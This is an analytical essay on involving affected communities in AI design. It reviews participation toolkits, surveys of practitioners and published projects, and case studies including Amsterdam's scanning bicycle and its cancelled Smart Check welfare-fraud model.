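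ECNL wants developers to examine whether anyone needs a system before they design it. It warns that consultation may reveal that a project's basic premise is harmful. The organisation running the consultation still makes the decision, but it should tell people beforehand what they can't change, so that they can choose whether to take part. Civil society groups can also use ECNL's framework to judge whether to accept an invitation.

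Some of the framework's examples need care. One tool is a chart where the team places groups by how strongly AI affects them and how much influence they have. ECNL's sample chart lists older people as an example of a group that has little influence and is little affected by AI. That would be a bad starting point for the inspection project, since an older tenant may spend all day in a dangerous home. Teams have to fill in the chart afresh for each system.

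Data & Society's toolkit covers less of the process but in more practical detail. The team uses an outreach plan to identify community organisations and a template to email them. It then holds two sessions with each group. The first explains AI through either a 90-minute class or a 45-minute exercise with ChatGPT. In the second, participants discuss their hopes, expectations and concerns about the system under assessment. The toolkit includes scripts, slides and consent forms, many of them also in Spanish. It also has a template for the final report, which Data & Society recommends publishing and sharing with the communities that took part.

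A city could hold these sessions as late as the week before launch, but it would then lose the benefit of part of the toolkit, because Data & Society wants assessments to explore alternatives, such as hiring more inspectors.

IEEE 7000 is for engineers and their managers. A team first describes how the proposed system would operate and whom it would affect. It then gathers values from stakeholders, using ethical theories to prompt ideas about the system's consequences, how it might affect people's character, and which duties it might violate. The team ranks these values and records them in a register. It derives requirements from each value, then designs the system to meet them and to reduce the risk of violating them. It also keeps stakeholders informed about how it has addressed their concerns.

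The standard in effect turns Van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements into a company procedure. In the inspection project, the register might list "security of the home", with a requirement that no closure order goes out until the housing office has confirmed a place for the family. An auditor could trace that requirement back to the value. But a company that follows the process conforms to the standard even if it ranks the values badly, and the company decides the final ranking.

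### Advice for companies and questions for activists

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, wrote *Guidance for Inclusive AI* for developers who are new to public engagement. The guidance argues for engagement on both ethical and business grounds, since engagement can improve products and increase market share. It describes five uses for engagement: studying a market, collecting data, looking for risks, testing products and overseeing them after release. By studying the market, a team can find out whether people need an AI product at all.

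This definition of engagement is broad enough to include ordinary consumer research. A company could count a focus group on the colour of a button as user testing. But Partnership on AI recommends looking beyond the average user to people at the margins. It acknowledges that companies avoid doing so because engagement can delay a release and reveal harms they would then have to deal with, when they might have preferred "plausible deniability".

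The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is for people outside the organisation. Researchers in Seattle developed it with community groups and the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. It gives residents questions to put to officials and vendors about a particular automated system. For the inspection model, residents might ask where the training data came from and who else will see the list. The toolkit has no step at which a developer decides whether to build, but activists can use the answers to campaign against a system even if its owners have no plans to reconsider it.

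### What two studies of toolkits found

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined 27 toolkits for AI ethics. They found 57 candidates by looking through research papers and running Google searches a practitioner might try, then chose a varied set that showed signs of use. Technology companies had produced 16 of the 27, and 11 included open-source code.

Most of these toolkits presented ethics as technical work for developers and data scientists, even when their documentation also described fairness as a social problem. Many recommended involving outsiders but gave little advice on how to find or work with them. The outsiders' role was to provide or receive information, and they had no power over the design. For example, Microsoft's Harms Modeling toolkit recommended that developers collaborate with designers, researchers and business decision-makers, who all help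 build the technology, but the exercise did not include the people the technology might harm. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, written for governments, called for "power-aware" community engagement but had no method for achieving it.

The toolkits also had little to offer employees with less power than their managers. Many were written as if a data scientist who noticed a problem could get it fixed, or as if the team would agree after talking it over. This may not help an employee whose manager wants to release the product quickly. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, contained resources for workplace organising. Wong and colleagues recommend treating ethics as collective action and supporting employees who need to ask their leaders for time and resources.

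The findings come from the toolkits' texts, not from the projects that used them. An experienced team could make up for missing advice on engagement, and a careless one could ignore good advice. The sampled toolkits were in English and chosen for variety, so the findings don't show how common these gaps are among all toolkits. But toolkits matter most to inexperienced teams, which are less likely to notice what is missing.

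In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) observed 17 early-career AI researchers, most of them master's students, using two toolkits in four online workshops. Participants had to list ways to make a fictional health chatbot responsible. Nokia's AI Design toolkit had 20 cards with open-ended prompts, while MIT's AI Blindspots toolkit had seven cards with examples and case studies.

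Participants came up with 153 ideas using Nokia's cards and 77 using MIT's. They had more ideas with Nokia's whichever toolkit they used first. However, Nokia's toolkit had nearly three times as many cards, and they had more ideas per card with MIT's, 11 compared with about 8. Participants tended to find Nokia's better for team discussions and MIT's better for learning alone.

They also found much of the advice hard to act on. One complained that Nokia's cards "did not provide any help except highlighting my ignorance" of legal matters. Another, asked repeatedly whether they had considered something, answered "no, and I didn't have time to". Nokia's tool showed progress without evaluating what people had typed, so a team could write nonsense and still feel it had done well.

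From these reactions, Sadek and colleagues drew six guidelines. Toolkits should:

- ask open questions that people can discuss together
- give examples and mention the people affected
- let users go back and forth between stages
- respond to what users write
- produce a document that the whole team can read
- build values into their advice, so that users have less to think about

I find the last guideline the least convincing. Participants were glad they could rely on the cards for unfamiliar values such as courtesy and calmness. This saves effort, but it also lets the toolkit's designers decide what those values require, when value sensitive design is meant to find that out from the people affected.

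The workshops could not test early involvement. All the participants were AI researchers, so nobody had to explain a model to a worried patient or respond to a patient's objections. The scenario also began after "initial planning and design" were complete, so participants had no reason to consider whether the company should build a chatbot.

### Do the newer toolkits fill the gaps?

Data & Society's toolkit gives the most practical help with involving people outside the project team. It includes a draft email, a consent form and a meeting plan, so a team that has never contacted a community organisation has somewhere to start. These materials can't replace the long relationships that Kim and colleagues' interviewees relied on, and a group that distrusts the city may ignore even a well-written email.

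ECNL's framework gives more help with power inside the organisation. It includes a chart of colleagues by their influence and support for the work, and advice on finding out why sceptics object. ECNL also recommends letting engineers deal with outside groups directly and rewarding them for it, because public policy staff often run the engagement and then lose contact with the product team. This addresses part of Wong and colleagues' criticism, but the framework relies on persuading senior managers and offers little to an employee whose managers refuse.

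HUDERIA covers social and legal questions that bias-measurement software would miss, and its zero questions make abandoning a project a normal outcome. It is weaker on involving outsiders, since a team can leave them out. IEEE 7000 makes stakeholders' values a formal part of engineering, but the company that wants to sell the system runs the process.

Under all four toolkits, the organisation that owns the project can hear every objection and still go ahead. A toolkit could recommend giving participants a veto, but only a law, a contract or the organisation itself can grant one. In Seattle, for example, residents can take the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit's questions to a council that must vote on new surveillance technology.

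Evidence about how teams use the toolkits comes mostly from the organisations that issue them. Data & Society developed its materials over 18 months of piloting and experiments, so there is some reason to think teams can use them. ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* reports that pilots with the social media platform Discord and the city of Amsterdam confirmed the value of starting early. ECNL helped run both pilots, so they don't show what a team would do with the document alone.

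Slides from the Council of Europe (2024) mention a piloting programme for HUDERIA, but the Council does not seem to have published any results. It has also begun training people. The Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* reports that a three-day course in Strasbourg in June 2025 was designed for about 90 participants. Attendance is evidence of interest in the method, but not that the method changes decisions.

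A better test would compare projects that used a toolkit with similar ones that did not, but there seems to be no published comparison for any of the four. It would also help to know how many projects teams abandon after answering HUDERIA's zero questions, but this would be hard to find out because organisations have little reason to announce that they decided not to build something.

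## How often are affected people involved early, and what may they decide?

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with what AI practitioners reported about their own projects, to find out how far companies' practice matches the guidance. The documents came from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International but no private companies. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving affected people as a way to give them more power over decisions. Involvement was also expected to help developers understand the setting in which people would use the system (26 organisations) and to reveal risks (22).

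### What companies do

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one particular system, so that respondents would report what had happened rather than what they approved of.

In the survey, 28 percent of practitioners said their system affects the general public, but only 4 percent had involved the public. At most, then, about one in seven of those whose system affects the public had involved it. For people affected by a system they don't use, the corresponding figures were 32 percent and 11 percent. By contrast, 58 percent of practitioners had involved typical users.

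Teams did not seem more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it. Kallina and colleagues found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public. But the test for the public could easily have missed a real difference, because 4 percent of 130 is about five people.

The most common methods were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), which both normally happen after a team has settled what the product is for. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, and one said it began once there was "something that we can give away or show". None had set a system's objectives with its intended users or other affected people. Objectives nearly always came from the interviewees' own managers or a client's managers. Three interviewees did ask outsiders whether the objective was worth pursuing, which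 gives people a chance to stop a bad idea but not to propose a different one.

The reasons practitioners gave for involving people help to explain the pattern. Fifty-eight percent wanted to understand people's needs and 48 percent wanted to make the product easier to use, but only 11 percent wanted to give affected people a say.

These percentages can't be taken as estimates for the whole industry. Kallina and colleagues found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own online networks. Most respondents were men and based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who were already interested in it. The researchers argue that less interested practitioners might involve people even less. That is plausible, but the survey could also have undercounted involvement,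 because a programmer may not know whom colleagues in another department have consulted.

### What research projects let people decide

Published projects that call themselves participatory might be expected to do better. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers of this kind, mostly to see which decisions were open to participants:

| What participants could influence | Projects, out of 80 |
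|---|---|
| The user interface, such as how the system explains its output | 80 |
| The system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| The model, such as its features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Whether to use AI at all | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. Just three involved community members from beginning to end.

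The zero in the table is partly a result of how the researchers found the projects. They looked for papers about designing an AI system, so they would have missed teams that were persuaded not to build one. The figure shows that published AI projects did not offer participants the choice not to build the system, but it doesn't show how often communities have stopped a project.

In some of the projects, stand-ins replaced the people affected. One team designing a health counselling bot worked with actors trained to play patients, and another asked educators to imagine themselves as children. Stand-ins are easy to recruit and can join on the first day. An actor may well notice that a question sounds cold, but has no authority to reject the bot on a patient's behalf.

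### What two reviews from 2026 add

The most recent map of the field seems to show much earlier involvement. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, built a public atlas of 131 projects from Magana Arango and Shilton's collection and from further searches. A project can count at more than one stage:

| Stage with documented participation | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
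| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People helped formulate the problem in 65 percent of these projects, but could shape the scope and purpose in only 10 percent of the papers in Delgado's collection. This difference doesn't show progress over three years, because the two collections differ in what they include. Mushkani left out projects in which outsiders had no documented way to influence a decision, a rule that would probably have excluded many of Delgado's 80 papers. The atlas also covers work that rarely appears in research papers, such as cities' public registers of algorithms. Mushkani warns that the counts describe the collection and do not estimate how common any practice is. A project also counts toward the 65 percent if people had some influence on the problem without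 choosing it themselves.

The two collections' figures are closer for participation in the model itself. Participants took part in model development in 9 of Mushkani's 131 projects and in training in 16, and they could influence the model in 8 of Delgado's 80. Pittsburgh's food donation algorithm, in which each participant built a model of their own judgment, is still unusual.

The atlas shows that communities run a fair number of projects themselves. Mushkani classed 39 of the 131 as community-led, the largest category, and only six as public consultation. Delgado and colleagues had found only a handful of projects in which participants drove any part of the design. However, Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and relied on public documents, many of them the projects' own accounts of their work.

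Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, reviewed a narrower set of studies: human-computer interaction research explicitly concerned with justice. They started with 202 articles published between 2019 and mid-2025 and kept 26, of which 18 focused on the earliest phase, defining the problem. But at least five of those 18 mainly proposed a theory or method, so they show that researchers want to involve people early, but not that anyone was involved early in practice.

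Participants in these studies seldom came from community-run organisations. One exception was a coalition of San Diego residents who had organised to demand a say over the city's "smart" streetlights. Together with researchers, they held a "Slightly Dystopian" hackathon and made mock-ups of possible uses for the streetlights' data. The coalition valued the mock-ups more as a way to interest other residents in the problem than as product ideas.

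Lupetti and colleagues hoped to collect good examples that others could copy, but concluded that even research committed to justice "struggles to meet its promises". Their sample leans heavily towards the United States, with 16 of the articles written entirely by researchers working there, and it leaves out activists who never publish in academic journals. Researchers now pay more attention to the start of a project, but there is still little evidence that participants can decide more at that stage.

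### Why teams don't ask earlier

The first obstacle is that somebody else has usually set the objective. An industry researcher told Delgado and colleagues that targets come from the top of the organisation "and then trickle down". In the public sector, a legislature may make the decision. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that some agencies had been working under laws that required AI tools for assessing risk. Those agencies could ask people how to use the tools, but not whether to use them.

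Deadlines and funding make it harder to build relationships before a project starts. Academics need quick publications to get tenure, and student projects often have to fit into a single semester. One researcher planned a multi-year project in the hope of finding funding later. If the funding doesn't come, the project stops after community partners have already given their time to it.

Some teams also expect answers their managers won't like. Eight of Kallina's ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". This interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management cared only about bad press. More time and money would not solve this, because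 a well-funded team can still avoid asking a question whose answer might end the project.

The law can change what managers want to know. Only 28 percent of survey respondents gave legal requirements as a reason for involving people, but those who did ranked them as their second most important reason. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to explain, in an assessment at the very start of development, how they agreed on the system's objective with the people affected. For cities, *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes making participation part of commissioning and procurement. Both rules would apply earlier than the EU AI Act's impact assessment.

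### Unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

Critics of participatory AI worry that organisations can benefit from involving people even when it changes little. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), an early warning against "participation-washing", distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

Participation as work includes everything people do, often unknowingly, that makes AI systems function. Google Maps predicts traffic from the movements of drivers' phones, and people who pick out photos to prove they are human may be labelling training data. Much of this work is unpaid, and even paid workers rarely have any influence. A project can therefore involve many people without being democratic. For example, more than 49,000 people in 167 countries checked and sorted the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that shaped modern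 image recognition, according to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022).

Whether such work should count as participation is debatable. A driver using a map has not been invited to design anything, and Birhane and colleagues themselves write that to participate "requires knowing that one is participating". The work still raises a question of fairness. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out, and pay those who agree. These demands are reasonable, but a fairly paid labeller could still have no say in what the system is for.

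Sloane and colleagues' criticism of consultation is closer to what Kallina and colleagues found. Consultations tend to be short and to end when the organiser has what it needs. For instance, where cities require workshops before they grant a building permit, the experts can hold the workshop and ignore what residents say. Participation as justice would mean a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues doubt that a company can offer this, because a business grows by selling one product in many places, while a partnership has to be built anew in each place.

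Birhane and colleagues are concerned about co-optation, in which an organisation uses participants' voices to support "predetermined aims". They point to colonial Africa in the 1920s, where British officials governed through local chiefs, which gave their rule an appearance of consent. American companies set a more ordinary precedent in the 1970s and 1980s, when they took up participatory design to make better office products at lower cost. Their customers got better products, but the workers who helped with the design gained little power.

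The colonial comparison shows how participation can lend authority to a decision that people were not free to reject. It is less useful for judging an ordinary design workshop, which people can usually leave. Birhane and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, want participation to grow, with more clarity about whom it serves, but they warn against treating it as a substitute for regulation.

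In a newer version of the criticism, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that public participation in AI governance has become very good at documenting what communities think "without allowing it to constrain institutional power". One proposed remedy is the ledger described in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which would record how people's contributions influenced a system and what they are owed. Residents could then see more easily when an agency had ignored them, but they would still need a court, a council or a contract to make the agency act.

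### Is a little involvement better than none?

Several researchers defended limited involvement to Delgado and colleagues. One admitted that "participatory" often means two hours of involvement, but thought this was "better than nothing". This researcher thought full participation was absurd, because participants would have to come to the office and make every decision, and would no longer "have a life to live".

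Late testing can still find faults, which benefits the people who use the system. Wikipedia's organisers, for example, noticed that some of the people a finished tool suggested were vandals. Kallina and colleagues also accept that companies' current practice gives the companies some understanding of risks and of the setting, at least for groups that matter to their revenue.

The defence is weaker when an organisation gets credit for the involvement itself. Canada's scoring system for government software gives credit for consultation even if nothing changes, and that credit can help the software qualify for lighter rules. The people affected could then end up with less protection than if nobody had consulted them. Delgado and colleagues describe other participation that may be worse than none, such as a token exercise that replaces a more serious one or strengthens those who already dominate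 a community.

Participants' lack of time is a good reason not to ask them about everything, but it doesn't explain why teams so often spend a two-hour session on the interface. A group of benefit claimants could use the same two hours to discuss whether a program should look for fraud or for people who are missing out on payments. This discussion wouldn't require a prototype, and the group's answer could change everything the team did afterwards.

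Delgado and colleagues recommend that each team specify how much authority participants will have. A company that only wants to know whether people can find the right button can call the exercise user testing and pay the testers, without claiming to have shared power.

### What growers in Detroit asked for

*Designing for Proactive Accountability* (Katzman, Green and Dillahunt, 2026) describes what happened when researchers consulted a community before choosing a technology. The researchers had a grant to explore how technology could improve access to food in Detroit. Over three months, one of them visited 12 urban farms and gardens and talked to 24 people who worked or volunteered there. The growers said they needed new technology less than they needed money for social programs that already worked. The researchers could not give the growers the grant money because the funder wanted technology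 projects that would stimulate the economy. Instead, they asked how the community would want to govern new technology.

They then held three online workshops with 25 people from the city's food sovereignty movement, which wants communities to control how food is grown and shared. About two thirds were Black. Participants received $100 for a workshop and another $50 if they completed a workbook beforehand.

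The participants did not oppose machines, and some liked the idea of a weeding robot. Their objections came from experience. One grower had tried a composting robot and had to interrupt her planting to open and close its door and to empty and clean its buckets. She said she lost 40 minutes to a device that was supposed to help.

They wanted much more than consultation. They asked for community ownership of the technology and its data, so that anyone who wanted a map of the city's farms, for example, would have to explain why before getting it. They also wanted binding agreements with "legal teeth", and one participant suggested terms that residents could enforce in a small claims court. Several had little faith in community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a neighbourhood something in return for its support, because they doubted that anyone could enforce the promises.

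The participants kept returning to the cooperative as a model, and one called it an "ancestral technology". Members own a cooperative together and agree on its rules when they set it up, so they already have a procedure to follow when someone breaks them. Having such a procedure mattered more to these participants than asking developers to predict every harm.

Katzman and colleagues recruited people from a movement that was already building cooperatives, and one of the two scenarios in the workbook featured a platform run by a growers' collective. Both may have made participants more likely to suggest cooperatives, although they also named successful ones in Detroit. Other communities might prefer a regulator, or a veto like the one Seattle's council has over surveillance technology. The workshops produced proposals but no working agreement with a developer.

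A community gains little independence by owning a self-driving delivery van if it still relies on the manufacturer for repairs. Participants warned that cooperatives can't protect a neighbourhood from property speculators or government surveillance, and that members may start to put their own profit first. The researchers also struggled to find a local organisation to take charge of the work. People in the movement thought the work was necessary but were already overworked and underpaid.

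## Has early involvement changed AI systems?

The Detroit workshops ended in proposals, so they can't show whether a community's advice changes a system that people go on to use. Two projects in Amsterdam and one in rural India went beyond proposals. The Amsterdam projects are especially useful to compare because the city consulted people about both systems within a few years, then kept one and dropped the other.

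Involvement can have four kinds of effect, and each needs its own evidence:

- It can change the design, for example by removing a variable from a model. A project's records can show this.
- It can change the decision to build, if a team drops or replaces a project because of what people told it.
- It can change results for those affected, such as how many people a city wrongly investigates. Somebody has to count these once the system is in use.
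- It can change how far people trust the organisation, which a survey can measure.

These effects do not always occur together. A team might act on every comment and still harm the people who made them, or win their trust without changing anything important.

| Project | Design | Decision to build | Results for those affected | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's scanning vehicle | Several reported changes | Some residents questioned it, but the city went ahead | No data | Participants reported more trust |
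| Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model | Fewer variables | Advisers said stop; the city stopped 20 months later, after a failed pilot | Wrong flags, by group | No data |
| Discord's safety tools for teenagers | No specific change | No data | No data | No data |
| Commons Connect, India | Villagers' knowledge added to maps | No data | No data | No data |
| Child welfare workshops, United States | No system to change | Opinions only | No data | Opinions of the agencies, but no sign of a change |

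### Amsterdam's scanning vehicle

Many of Amsterdam's bridges and quay walls are too weak for heavy loads, so the city bans heavy objects in several places. Its enforcement department asked the city's Computer Vision Team to try finding containers, scaffolding and portable toilets with a camera on a vehicle. According to *Object Recognition Public Space*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, software blurs people and number plates, looks for the objects and alerts an inspector, who decides whether to investigate.

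ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) gives the fullest account of the residents' role. ECNL co-wrote the engagement framework that the city was testing, so it had an interest in a good result. The account describes three stages. First, a survey of 862 residents identified their main concerns. About 40 respondents then joined a focus group to discuss trade-offs and alternatives. Finally, a panel of 15, including supporters and critics of AI, worked on the design over several sessions. The city set aside €30,000 for participation, and its tender required the supplier to allow for residents' input.

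ECNL credits this process with changes to how long the city keeps data, how the vehicle looks and identifies itself, and when, where and how often it scans.

The city's account, City of Amsterdam (2024), supports part of this. It confirms the survey, which went to members of a standing research panel in August 2023, and adds that about two thirds of them were positive about scanning cars. Ten residents came to the first meeting in February 2024. That spring they and the city's partners discussed four options for storing data, from keeping many images to keeping only an object's location. They also suggested lights, stickers and QR codes to make the vehicle, by then a bicycle, easier to recognise. The account does not mention the focus group or the €30,000, or specify which storage option the team adopted.

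Some of the privacy protection also came before the panel. *Ethical data collection public space*, the City of Amsterdam's plan for involving residents, shows that the team had already built its image recognition software and begun anonymising the pictures. Residents joined early enough to influence the bicycle and its rules, but the enforcement department had already settled the purpose.

People in the focus group nevertheless asked whether the vehicle should exist at all, and raised less intrusive alternatives. According to ECNL, the team let them discuss this and did not dismiss it as out of scope. But ECNL names no alternative that the city chose over scanning, and the pilot went ahead. According to the Algorithm Register, the city completed the pilot successfully in 2024. The register lists the system as "in use" but mentions only a "possible" follow-up project, so it is unclear whether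 the bicycles now patrol regularly.

None of these accounts measures results for the people in the pictures, such as how many remain recognisable. According to the register, the blurring software is about 95 percent accurate for people close to the camera. At that rate, about 50 of every 1,000 people the bicycle photographed at close range would stay unblurred, although a tree or something similar would partly hide most of those 50. To show that the panel had improved privacy, the city would need to compare a figure like this, or the number of images it keeps, before and after the panel's changes.

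The evidence on trust comes from the participants, who told the organisers they had more faith in the city's willingness to use feedback. That is believable, since they had spent months with the team and seen it act on some of their suggestions, but it is weak evidence of how other residents feel. In July 2024, researchers from the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences observed people's reactions to the bicycle in the street and found that many did not fully understand what it was for.

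### Smart Check

Smart Check could do people much more harm. Amsterdam began designing it in 2019 to score applications for welfare benefits and select some for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems more often. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

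The main account of Amsterdam's project is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In autumn 2021, about two years into the work, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. "We distrusted it from the start," one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters. Two more meetings did not persuade the council, and in March 2022 it called on the city to stop.

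According to the City of Amsterdam's summary, council members considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought the city would be using too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and they objected to its use of algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, leaving 15 in the model, and continued their work.

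In May 2022 the team tested the model on recent applications. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers then reweighted the training data so that, among past applications that had deserved investigation, those from people with a non-Western nationality counted less and those from people with a Western one counted more. This removed most of the gap, and the city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

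Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the bias had returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

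The City of Amsterdam gives a more positive account, saying the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it uses detailed counts of right and wrong flags that the city itself supplied. If investigations increased and the success rate barely changed, more people must have been investigated for nothing. But neither account could compare the two methods on the same applications because, according to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

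### How many cases were there to find?

The Participation Council argued in its letter that only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent. In the pilot, that would be

1,600 × 0.03 = 48

Suppose a good model caught 80 percent of these and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the 1,552 honest applicants. It would catch 38 people and send 155 others for investigation, so four out of five of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. This is why the council complained that the method was "disproportionate".

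The estimate of 48 may be too low, because the city was also looking for serious mistakes, which can leave an honest person in debt. But caseworkers' results suggest a similar number. They had flagged about 7 percent of people, which would be 112 out of 1,600, and more than half of investigations found nothing, which would leave fewer than 56 people.

The pilot had too few cases to provide strong evidence that the model was good at finding them. If the model had caught 60 percent of 50 cases, the margin of error would have been about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The low rate also counts against the old system, because caseworkers were looking for the same few people and also investigated many who had done nothing wrong.

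### Whose idea of fairness?

City officials had to decide what counted as equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports shows how much depended on this with figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the top row and against Dutch applicants in the bottom row. The city chose the top row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That is a sensible reason, but it is also a value judgment that people on welfare are well placed to discuss.

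Officials also chose which groups to protect. They corrected the model for nationality but did not check how it treated parents. When Lighthouse checked, it found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents caring for children full-time, and that the nationality correction had widened the gap. The Participation Council might well have raised the problem, since van der Vliet had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s. But by then the council had stopped working with the developers, who had carried on against its advice.

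The consultation clearly changed the design, but it probably did not make the results fairer, because the model was biased even without the variables the council had objected to. Including them might have made the bias worse, but no published analysis compares the model with and without them.

It is also hard to credit the council with the cancellation. Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination, one of the council's main worries. But the city had received the council's letter 20 months earlier and acted only after the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on the project, had also just recommended ending it.

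### Were caseworkers any fairer?

While developing Smart Check, the city ran the same bias test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city cancelled the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that the cancellation was "a bit like no decision", because many objections to the model apply to people too.

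Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. Cancelling the model protected applicants from a new source of unfair investigations, but did not remove the existing one.

### Timing or power?

In both Smart Check and the scanning vehicle project, Amsterdam had settled the purpose and done much of the technical work before residents were involved. The Participation Council gave its verdict on Smart Check two months before the test on recent applications and about a year before the pilot, so the city had plenty of time to stop. These dates don't strongly support the conclusion that Amsterdam consulted too late on Smart Check and did better with the scanning vehicle by starting earlier.

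The larger difference was that the panel wanted the bicycle to store less data and be easier to recognise, while the Participation Council did not want the model at all. The city could agree to the panel's requests and still find its containers. In both projects, the city was willing to change details but went ahead when people questioned whether the system should exist.

Two cases can't settle the question, especially when they differ this much. People who walk past a camera have less to lose than people who rely on benefits to pay their rent. The panel's organisers also made sure it included people who liked AI, whereas the Participation Council was a standing body whose members knew the benefits system well and had little reason to trust it.

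Earlier involvement might still have helped with Smart Check. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork claimants face and officials' suspicion of them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. In 2019 the city could have weighed these ideas against a fraud model before spending the half a million euros. By autumn 2021 it was presenting a fraud model and asking what people thought of it. But officials overruled the council in 2022, and they could have done the same in 2019.

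### Should the Participation Council have had a veto?

The first argument for a veto is that welfare recipients bear the risk. Amsterdam had about 35,000 of them at the end of 2024, and they can't apply in another city instead. If the council could have stopped the project in March 2022, the city would have saved some of the money and avoided trying out a flawed model on nearly 1,600 applications. Without that power, the council could only walk out, and when it did, the developers lost the advice of the people who knew most about being investigated.

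One objection is that 15 people may not speak for 35,000. Some applicants whom caseworkers wrongly investigate might have welcomed an attempt at a better system. Other residents pay for the benefits, and they elect a city council to weigh these interests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have backed the idea, because members felt strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, since the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. But if de Koning is right, a veto would have ruled out any model of this kind, however well it worked.

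A veto can also leave a bad status quo in place. The city measured its caseworkers' bias because it was building a system to compare them with. If the project had ended in March 2022, the city might never have found that bias.

The council objected partly because it predicted that the model would discriminate, which it did. It also argued that scoring applicants in this way violates their rights, and that argument would have been just as strong if the model had worked perfectly. The disagreement is therefore largely about who may decide what the city can do to people who apply for help, and neither the pilot's failure nor a better test can settle that.

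A narrower power would meet some of the objections. The city could have needed the Participation Council's agreement before the model affected any real applicant. Developers could still have studied old files and caseworkers' mistakes without it. The elected city council could have overruled a refusal in a public vote. But its members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, just before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

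Meanwhile, the team could have scored new applications in the background, with caseworkers still making the decisions. Investigators would have had to review some extra files without consequences for the applicants, as in the 2022 test. This would have been slower but would have given the city the direct comparison with caseworkers that the pilot lacked.

Such a power would also need protection from the city. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The formal decision, City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024), cites an evaluation which found that the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Under City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), benefit clients or representatives of their organisations hold at least six of a maximum of twelve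 seats on the Participation Council's successor.

### Teenagers on Discord and wells in India

ECNL's other pilot was at Discord, where it worked with several teams on algorithmic tools to keep teenagers safe online. ECNL names no feature or decision at Discord that changed as a result, so this pilot mainly shows that a company was willing to try the method. Neither pilot was compared with a similar project that involved people late, so they can't confirm ECNL's view that starting early helps.

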